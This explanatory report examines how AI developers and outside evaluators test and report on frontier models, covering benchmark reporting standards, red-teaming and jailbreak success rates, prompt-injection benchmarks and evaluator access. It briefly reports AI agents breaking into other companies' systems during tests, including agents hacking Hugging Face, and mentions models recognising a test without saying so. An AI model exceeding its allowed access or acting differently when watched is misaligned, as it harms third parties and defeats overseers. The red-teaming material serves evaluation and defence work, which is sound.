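Developers publish the tests behind their release decisions in model reports, also called system cards. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for how these reports should present benchmark results on chemical and biological misuse. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

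STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance.** The report should describe the feared attacker and the ability being tested, say which scores would rule a danger in or out, and give a sample question.
- **Construction and grading.** It should give the number and type of questions, and say who or what graded the answers and how anyone checked the grades.
- **Elicitation.** It should name the exact model version, the safeguards that were active and the methods used to bring out the model's best performance.
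- **Performance.** It should give the number of runs and the uncertainty, along with results under other test conditions.
- **Baseline.** It should compare the model with people, or explain why it doesn't and offer another comparison.
- **Interpretation.** It should state the conclusion and what evidence would have changed it. It should also say how long staff had to consider the results before release and whether they disagreed.

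Each criterion earns a full point, half a point or nothing. The information has to be in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

A worked example in STREAM shows what a threshold should look like. In it, an imagined developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would require further testing. It would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, because multiple-choice questions are much easier than helping with real laboratory work.

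McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM assesses how a test is reported, not its quality. A developer could get full marks for a badly flawed test by describing it well enough for readers to see the flaws. For example, an agent that did nothing could pass many of τ-bench's airline tasks, and perfect documentation would not have prevented that.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored three reports from spring 2025 against a set of criteria. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, which leaves 23 to compare. Sixteen of these were at least partly met by at least one report for at least one test, and eight were fully met. The reports typically met far fewer for any single test.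 The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, the Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

Some of the omissions could have changed a reader's conclusions. OpenAI tested o3 on a version of a virology troubleshooting test that asks for one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, which requires the model to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version did not show this improvement in a potentially dangerous skill, and OpenAI's report did not explain that its choice of version might matter.

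Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed a modest gain over the previous one. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found Gemini ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others. Their comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of one test, but it gives a very different impression of the model.

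None of the three reports included a sample question, full details of elicitation or concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. The last omission matters most because those conditions would connect the score to the claim of safety. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes the same criticism more bluntly, saying that models often seem to score highly and companies usually don't explain why those scores indicate safety.

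All three scorers had helped write STREAM, although they let the companies object to their judgements before publication. The reports they chose were among the most detailed of the time, so the average report was probably worse. The models in those reports are now several generations old, and reporting may have changed since.

STREAM also leaves out red-teaming and human uplift studies. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A company could therefore get a perfect STREAM score with more than half of its biological testing unexamined.

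### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined the tests themselves. The researchers started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model helped narrow them to 522. From these, a team of 29 experts selected 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. They recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure, what tasks and scoring it used, and what evidence connected the two.

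Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Contested definitions are a particular problem for safety benchmarks, which often target concepts such as "harmlessness" that researchers define in different ways. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

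Building a benchmark from existing material is convenient but can distort the result. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score does not show that a model can handle larger ones. Formatting rules can also distort results, because a model that knows the answer may still get the format wrong. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format such as JSON. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such side skills separately or letting the model try again.

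The percentages are approximate because judging validity is uncertain. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers independently, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing on about 76% of papers. Errors of that size would not turn 16% into a majority.

The review mainly identifies missing evidence of validity rather than invalid tests, because a benchmark that doesn't define what it measures may still contain good questions. It also covers only conference papers. Developers' private tests for weapons knowledge could be better, because developers can afford expert question writers, or worse, because no conference reviewers have seen the tests.

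### How many benchmarks are saturated

Even a valid benchmark can become saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common this is among 60 text benchmarks, chosen mostly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

saturation index = exp(−(gap ÷ standard error of the gap)²)

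The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when it is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They replaced the number of questions with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. For a benchmark of 400 questions on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 91%, their method gives a standard error of about 8 points and an index of 0.78, which counts as highly saturated. Using the actual number of questions gives a standard error of 1.8 points and an index below 0.01, which is in the lowest category. A conventional test would also find the difference between the two models statistically significant.

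Akhtar and colleagues tested how much this choice matters. Using the actual number of questions kept the benchmarks in roughly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same category. The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated. It can also be high when the leading models all do badly, because it measures only how close their scores are to each other.

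Saturation was more common among benchmarks more than five years old (54.5%) than among those less than two years old (42.9%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions had lower saturation, but this is partly a result of the formula, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap.

Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping test questions private does not prevent saturation. Their sample contained only four private benchmarks, which is too few to tell. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 93%. The conclusion is still plausible, because models can reach top scores on a private test by becoming more capable.

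### What to publish and what to withhold

Some tests are too dangerous to publish in full. A test of weapons knowledge may contain correct instructions for making a weapon, and a full account of a successful jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) lets other people repeat it.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes selective disclosure, which gives different audiences different levels of detail. If an evaluator found that a model gives usable advice on making a nerve agent, the public would learn the purpose of the test, the method, the model settings, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest. Trusted bodies such as government institutes could see the questions under suitable controls. The developer would get the prompts that produced the advice, so that it could fix the problem.

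When a dataset is too dangerous to release, the Canadian institute wants evaluators to explain how they built and checked it, possibly with invented examples. STREAM lets developers black out the dangerous parts of a sample question. They can also omit other sensitive details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body confirms this in the model report.

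Keeping questions out of training data may require even more secrecy. The Canadian institute thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large share of a test to protect it, since developers can use the published part to generate similar training material. The private part would then need its own independent check for wrong answers.

The danger of misuse explains few of the omissions the audits found. Temperature settings, test dates and the average scores of human experts would not help anyone build a weapon, so developers could publish them in full. Reed and colleagues point out that some gaps would take only a few sentences to fill.

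Elicitation methods are harder to disclose, because a prompt that brings out a model's dangerous knowledge could help an attacker, and the developer may also regard its methods as a trade secret. Yet without those details, readers can't judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak attempt to test it. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish what they can and give the rest to a third party, which would state publicly whether the elicitation followed good practice. Readers would then have to rely on the third party's competence and independence from the developer.

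## Red-teaming: methods, tools and comparability

Auditors have less to check in red-teaming than in a benchmark, whose published settings they can compare against a list. This is because red-teamers invent much of the test as they go, and each attempt depends on the model's last answer. The international network's best-practice document does not cover red-teaming, so most of the evidence on how people do it comes from practitioners, developers' reports and comparisons with the older practice of red-teaming computer networks.

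### How an exercise runs

When a developer hires an outside team to test whether a new model's safeguards stop people from using it for cyberattacks, the two sides first settle the scope. *Red-teaming*, an essay by a practitioner, describes how teams must choose between breadth and depth because much of the work is slow and few tools speed it up. A team can sample every kind of attack and learn a little about each, or spend two weeks on one kind of malicious web link and learn nothing about whether the model would help build a phishing site.

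The team also needs a threat model, a description of the attacker it will imitate. A casual attacker with a free account and a criminal group with money and expertise would use different methods and give up at different points.

Then the developer decides what access to give the team, which may get the bare model or the finished product. The product usually adds classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests). Testing the product shows whether these safeguards work. If the team gets past them, it also learns what the model can do without them, which may be very little if the instructions the model gives are wrong.

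The attackers can be people or software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an automated attacker, a language model that acts as a human red-teamer. It can call the protected model up to 400 times, and it finds out when a request has been blocked. Each task has a goal that software can verify, such as encrypting a simulated victim's files.

Someone then has to judge which attempts succeeded. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that its policy allowed everything the model had done in them. Four of the sessions ended in a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), but a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Fable 5.1 therefore produced no exploits alone but contributed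 to four. Either count is defensible, and Anthropic, which sells the model, made the final decision. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports a similar disagreement in June, when a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch and Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak.

Successful attacks also differ in severity. Anthropic has drafted a scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4 for cyber jailbreaks. Assessors score how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The score depends on the date because existing tools improve. A jailbreak that made a model find the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. Every scanner now detects that flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero today.

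Finally, the team reports what it found and the developer tries to fix it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes retesting the model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds.

### How one system gets two success rates

Red-teamers often summarise their results as an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is usually the share of goals the attackers reached, such as getting instructions for a phishing site, not the share of attacks that succeeded. The rate depends on how many attempts the attackers had at each goal.

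Attack success rates depend on the number of attempts allowed, as pass@k scores do on benchmarks. If each independent attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 10 attempts and 63% in 100. Two evaluators could therefore correctly report 1% and 63% for the same system if one measured success per attempt and the other measured success within 100 attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this mismatch in a published comparison. The reported success rates were 89% of goals for a new attack and 31% for an older one, but the new attack had 392 attempts at each goal and the older one had only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. They also tried plain requests, with no jailbreak, on an old Llama model. With 50 attempts at each goal, these requests succeeded at least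 once on 83% of goals. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had succeeded on 88% of goals on that model, though with a different judge.

Attack attempts rarely all have the same chance of success. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks and had success rates of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, according to VentureBeat. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. They were lower probably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others. For example, if half the tasks were impossible to attack and each attempt at the rest had a 10% chance, the rates would be 5%, 33% and 50%. Readers therefore can't calculate the hundred-attempt rate from the one-attempt rate, so evaluators have to publish both.

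An automatic judge can also make two equally vulnerable systems appear different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, the measured success rates are 60% for one system and 46% for the other.

Some red-teaming requests should not count as harmful. One set of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the set's ten requests about politics and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case.

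### What two system cards report

The September 2026 system cards for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra share one test, a Gray Swan benchmark of prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will obey them. Gray Swan collected about 1,800 attacks from public contests. Anthropic reports an estimated 1.0% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts against Fable 5.1, and OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance for GPT-6 Astra.

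The two versions of the benchmark were nearly the same size (1,804 and 1,810 attacks), so Fable 5.1 probably resists these attacks better. But the benchmark changes over time. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 at its launch, and the September card gives 4.8% for the same model, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added. Comparing the older figure with GPT-6 Astra's would exaggerate the gap. Models used in the contests also tend to do worse on the benchmark, because contestants tailored their attacks to them. Anthropic therefore leaves those models out of its comparison.

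The companies' other results are much harder to compare. OpenAI's jailbreak tests target the model alone, and one measures how often it refuses a fixed set of adversarial requests. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 at launch, according to SC Media, but it could adapt over 400 turns and also faced the model's safeguards. A customer could therefore learn almost nothing about which model is safer by comparing the 91.5% and 5.4% figures.

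Journalists make such comparisons anyway. A table in VentureBeat gives attacks on Opus 4.5 a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt and 0% after 200, which is impossible in a single test because extra attempts can't undo a success. The first figure comes from coding tasks and the second from tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. Results depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported the reverse pattern for the later Opus 4.6: the success rate after 200 attempts was 0% in a coding test, but in a screen-based test it was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

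The strength of the attacker can matter even more. Gray Swan ran two versions of its automated attacker, Shade, on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It had trained the second version for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic gives the share of attempts that succeeded, here with the models' reasoning on and without its extra defences against prompt injection:

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
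|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |

Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 in the first column and much less safe in the second. Anthropic regards both tests as harsher than real life because Gray Swan trained the attackers on the same scenarios it used for scoring. Success rates are also much higher when counted by scenario instead of by attempt. The earlier attacker succeeded in 9.3% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, but it succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios (78%).

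The figures for Fable 5.1 mostly reflect the behaviour of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1's classifiers pass requests to Opus 4.8 when they detect a possible cyber risk, and Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests in the first test. None of the attacks that Fable 5.1 handled itself succeeded, but its classifiers had let those requests through, so the result doesn't show how it would have handled the rest. Customers would get the same substitution, so 9.3% is a fair figure for the product but not for the model itself. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers had already complained that they couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or sent them to the older model.

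### What AI red-teamers can learn from network security

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red-teaming should become a branch of cyber red-teaming, whose practitioners have had decades to work out how to run an exercise. It draws on a review of 69 papers about cyber red-teaming and 99 about AI red-teaming. None of the AI papers described either the preparatory stage in which a team and its client agree terms or a scan of the software around the model, and none of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component.

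Cybersecurity red teams agree on written rules of engagement before they start. The rules define the scope, the threat model, which actions are off limits and when the testers may publish, and they also protect the testers legally. The teams imitate the methods of known attackers and use maintained tool collections such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, which make their work easier to repeat.

Sinha and colleagues found that AI teams often lack all of this. Some researchers work hard to extract information that an attacker could find with a web search. Others attack the model and ignore easier routes through the surrounding software. However, the review covers published papers, and companies may agree terms with their testers without publishing them.

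One difference from conventional security testing is that model behaviour is probabilistic, which makes a repair hard to confirm. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time and a developer's attempted fix does nothing, there is still a 36% chance that the jailbreak will fail in all of 20 retests. It would take 59 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. A conventional exploit that worked every time before a patch needs far fewer retests.

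Repairs are also rarely complete. Programmers can fix many software flaws with a small code change, but many weaknesses in AI models have no known full fix. Researchers have spent over a decade studying images altered to fool image classifiers, with little progress. Sinha and colleagues reply that network security has unfixable flaws too, such as Spectre, which affects modern processors. The security industry responds by blocking known exploits and adding further layers of defence. AI developers can reasonably follow the same approach, but they will need it far more often.

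Critics of the merger argue that AI is fundamentally different, and that it would be a mistake to impose cybersecurity's structure while the field is changing so quickly. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the AI or the software. Their argument is most convincing for agents, which reach files and websites through ordinary software. Experience of breaking into networks is of little help in assessing a chatbot's advice to a suicidal user, and Sinha and colleagues themselves recommend bringing in psychologists for such risks.

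### Whether the tools have caught up

Open-source AI red-teaming tools now look better than Sinha and colleagues suggested in 2025, when they described them as mostly research code that was often neither maintained nor able to run at scale. Microsoft's PyRIT and Nvidia's garak, a vulnerability scanner, are both available, as is DeepTeam since November 2025. VentureBeat called the range of tools "maturing" but said adoption was lagging.

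Outsiders can also run large exercises with free software. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used HackAgent, an open-source toolkit, to make hundreds of thousands of jailbreak attempts on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, covering 7,826 harmful goals. The toolkit logs every attempt, a practice Sinha and colleagues wanted built into tools. The researchers also had every apparent success judged a second time.

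But the developers' most important results come from automated attackers that outsiders don't have, such as Anthropic's automated red-teamer, OpenAI's GPT-Red and Gray Swan's Shade. An outside team with PyRIT still couldn't reproduce any figure in the table above. There are good reasons not to publish a program that successfully attacks leading models nine times out of ten, so better open-source tools will not make these results reproducible.

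### The dispute over a common protocol

The case for a common protocol is that red-teamers can't easily build on one another's work. *Red-teaming* notes that two exercises on the same model can differ completely in scope, access and timing, and calls for shared tools and more deliberate training. Quartz (2026) reports that, after the disputes over Fable 5, Anthropic similarly said the industry had no consistent way to evaluate and respond to jailbreaks.

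The argument against a fixed test is that it stops being adversarial once developers know the attacks. They can train their models to resist those attacks, and the models may still fail against new ones. *The attacker moves second* (Nasr et al., 2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, according to VentureBeat.

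Fixed tests also go out of date and tend to overstate new models' improvement over older ones. OpenAI has dropped two of its prompt-injection tests because recent models saturated them. In its fixed jailbreak test, older models refuse less often partly because the attacks were built to beat them. OpenAI took half of the attacks from an attacker it had not used in training. This is a good check on whether the new model has merely learned to recognise familiar attacks, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage.

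A compromise would standardise the scope, effort and reporting but let red-teamers choose their own attacks. Every report would state which safeguards were on, who attacked and for how long, what feedback they got, how the success rate rose with the number of attempts, and how often the judge was wrong. None of this information would help an attacker much. Anthropic's account of the Trajectory Labs exercise already provides much of it, including the disputed cases. The severity scale that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others fits this approach because it offers a common way to describe jailbreaks without restricting how people look for them. The scale is still a draft, and it will be of limited use unless independent assessors tend to give the same jailbreak the same score.

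Effort is the hardest of these to standardise. Both versions of Shade had 200 attempts at the same scenarios, but their success rates against Opus 5 were 2.7% and 90.9%. Likewise, 74 hours of work by experts is not equivalent to 74 hours by beginners. Evaluators can partly solve this by also running each new attacker on older models, as Gray Swan did, so that readers can tell a stronger model from a weaker attack.

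Red-teaming meant only to discover problems doesn't need most of these rules. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise only red-teaming used for measurement, and accept that much red-teaming is a search for examples. If a team finds one reliable way to get usable weapons advice from a model, the developer has to act on it whether the team made ten attempts or ten thousand.

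## The conditions under which outside evaluators work

An outside evaluator can test only what a developer provides, for as long as the developer allows. The two sides negotiate these terms case by case, and the public learns about them mainly when an evaluator discloses them. Most of the detailed disclosures come from two nonprofits, SecureBio and METR. These disclosures show that evaluators face constraints, but not how common the constraints are.

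### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations, including SecureBio and Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI. It publishes a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. The standard includes a checklist on the terms of the test and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

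SecureBio has published an account of how it applies AEF-1. It asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the developer plans to release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. It then reports which versions it received and whether its access was too limited to judge any aspect of the model. AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

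The evaluator chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the writing. SecureBio shows its report to the developer before publication so the developer can point out confidential business information. The developer cannot use this review to remove unfavourable results. When SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions.

The rules on conflicts of interest prohibit some ties and require evaluators to disclose others. Under AEF-1, a developer may not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. SecureBio also refuses any funding that depends on its findings, though it sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of a test. The ties to disclose on the checklist include, for example, anyone working on the evaluation who is also employed by the developer or a direct competitor.

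An evaluator can therefore accept poor conditions and still report against AEF-1. The standard gives readers the information they need to discount a weak test, but it doesn't require the developer to allow a better one.

### SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model in September 2026. OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and in the end received four business days, or six calendar days, according to NPR. Four business days is a fifth of the time AEF-1 describes as often necessary.

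Four days can be enough for automated benchmarks, but AISI estimates that full expert red-teaming takes weeks. If a team of experts has a 50% chance of finding a particular flaw in 20 days, and is equally likely to find it on any day it is still looking, its chance is about 16% in five days and 13% in four. On these assumptions, cutting the window from five days to four mattered much less than agreeing to only five in the first place.

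SecureBio's testing windows at OpenAI have varied in length. It had access to GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, from 2 to 9 April 2026 (SecureBio, 2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, it received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, a span of 15 weekdays that ended four days before the public release (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). One evaluator's tests are too few to establish a trend. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and he expects this to get worse.

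The extra time with GPT-6.2 Astra let SecureBio test OpenAI's fix for a weakness in the model's safeguards. SecureBio reported the weakness on the fifth weekday, and OpenAI sent updated versions a week later. With only four days, SecureBio might have found the weakness but could hardly have checked the fix.

### Levels of access

The same assessment shows why evaluators want more than the finished product. In one test, SecureBio measured whether several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as agents, could help someone get past the checks that DNA manufacturers use to spot orders for dangerous sequences.

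The model refused every request when it had all the safeguards that customers would face, so an evaluator with access only to the product would have found nothing wrong. SecureBio also had a version without the biological classifiers. The early release of that version refused only 2.1% of requests, while earlier OpenAI models tested in the same way had refused them all. Almost all the protection therefore came from the classifiers, which an attacker might get past with a jailbreak and which OpenAI can switch off for trusted users. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the problem on this benchmark, but weaker evidence that the model would refuse requests worded differently.

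A third version, with no biological safeguards, scored 69.8% on the task. This figure shows how much the model could help an attacker if every safeguard failed. GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.8%, so the newer model was no more dangerous on this measure.

Some proposals would give evaluators much deeper access. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues for controlled but substantial access to a model's internals and the origins of its training data. Researchers can use the internals to look for signs that a model has recognised a test without mentioning it, and the training data to check whether test questions have leaked into it. The table shows in simplified form what each level of access adds.

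| Access | What evaluators can find | Main added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Finished product | Whether the safeguards as a whole stop misuse | Leaks about an unreleased product |
| Model without outer filters | Whether the model itself refuses | A stolen login gives an attacker a less protected model |
| Model without safeguards | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | A stolen login gives an attacker the full capability |
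| Internals and training data | Hidden test awareness, leaked questions | Theft of the model or of trade secrets |
| Staff, records and internal systems | How the company handles incidents and safety decisions | Leaks of research plans and customer data |

Security risk is a serious objection to deeper access, because every new person and connection gives an attacker another way in. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* recommends layers of defence against insiders, cyberattacks and weak procedures. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), a report by the British defence think tank RUSI, matches types of access with types of risk in a matrix and proposes that the field agree on common access tiers. Google supported the project, and developers have a stake in how such tiers are defined. But common names for the tiers would help evaluators too, because "pre-release access" currently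 covers both a login to the finished product and a model with every safeguard removed.

Developers can lower the risk by letting evaluators query the model over a network, though this can expose the test questions. SecureBio's precautions include a set of tasks that it shares with nobody. It regularly checks whether models do worse on these than on its other tasks, which would suggest that the others had leaked. It also gives developers summary scores instead of results for each task, so that they can't train a model on the ones it failed.

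### Access that the public cannot check

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make outside evaluations useful now that developers have promised access. METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows that even with very good access, evaluators can produce results that outsiders struggle to check.

Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, Anthropic gave METR internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was a large part of the reason. Tests of released models could not have shown this directly.

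Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. The second reason is a genuine safety argument, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead. A second evaluator with the same access could confirm or dispute METR's estimate without publishing the details.

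The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, distinguishes between outside assessments that check a developer's own work and those that apply independent methods. Checking the developer's work costs less and can still reveal weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) checked a risk report that Anthropic had written in February and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

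### The promises of September 2026

In summer 2026, AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests, and developers came under pressure to let outsiders see more. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same day that his company would follow.

Anthropic announced its first partner on 18 September. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's. Its evaluators would be able to watch models develop during training, observe Anthropic's decisions and talk to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards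 yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

On the same day, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations proposed some, in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Signatories of this open letter included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

- **Independence.** Frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and its pay should not depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
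- **Several evaluators.** Each company should embed more than one organisation, with expertise in different risks, and let them say where they disagree.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact sensitive details, but only through a process with a time limit. Evaluators should also be able to speak directly to the board.
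- **Protection from retaliation.** An evaluator should not have to fear a lawsuit or the loss of its funding because of unflattering conclusions.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Accenture appears to fail the first condition. NPR found that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict. Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation work directly, which the signatories don't object to as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results.

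The arrangement does better on the second condition. It is not exclusive, and Anthropic expects to add other evaluators, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic was also talking to METR, which would use its own money. If METR and Accenture examined the same safeguards and reached different conclusions, readers could start to see whether the commercial relationship mattered.

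Later in September, President Trump presented voluntary commitments signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies promised to monitor their systems and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. That wording would allow a company to keep its promise by hiring a single evaluator of its own choosing.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

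In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during the summer. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records about the hack, and Korbak was its main technical contact with METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He added that talking to METR was his job, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. He worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question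 the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI disputes this account. It said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three described. It also said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns and was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* has the full statement. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources said the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, as Zvi Mowshowitz relays in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went further.

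OpenAI declined to go into detail, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, the dispute matters for embedded evaluation. The open letter's signatories wanted evaluators to have candid one-to-one conversations with staff, but the letter protects only the evaluators from retaliation. Employees who don't know which disclosures could end their careers will probably say less, even to an evaluator with access to the company's offices and systems. A company could reduce this uncertainty by putting in writing what its staff may tell each evaluator.

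OpenAI continued to use outside assessment, and in November it announced its first group of embedded assessors, including Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

### How independent the evaluators are

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), AEF-1's sharpest critic so far, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's members belong to a single network of people and donors with close ties to the AI industry. Much of the money comes from donors in the effective altruism movement, who have made AI risk one of their main causes. As an example of the personal ties, he cites Guidelight's chief executive, who used to advise OpenAI and later ran the AI programme at a philanthropic organisation.

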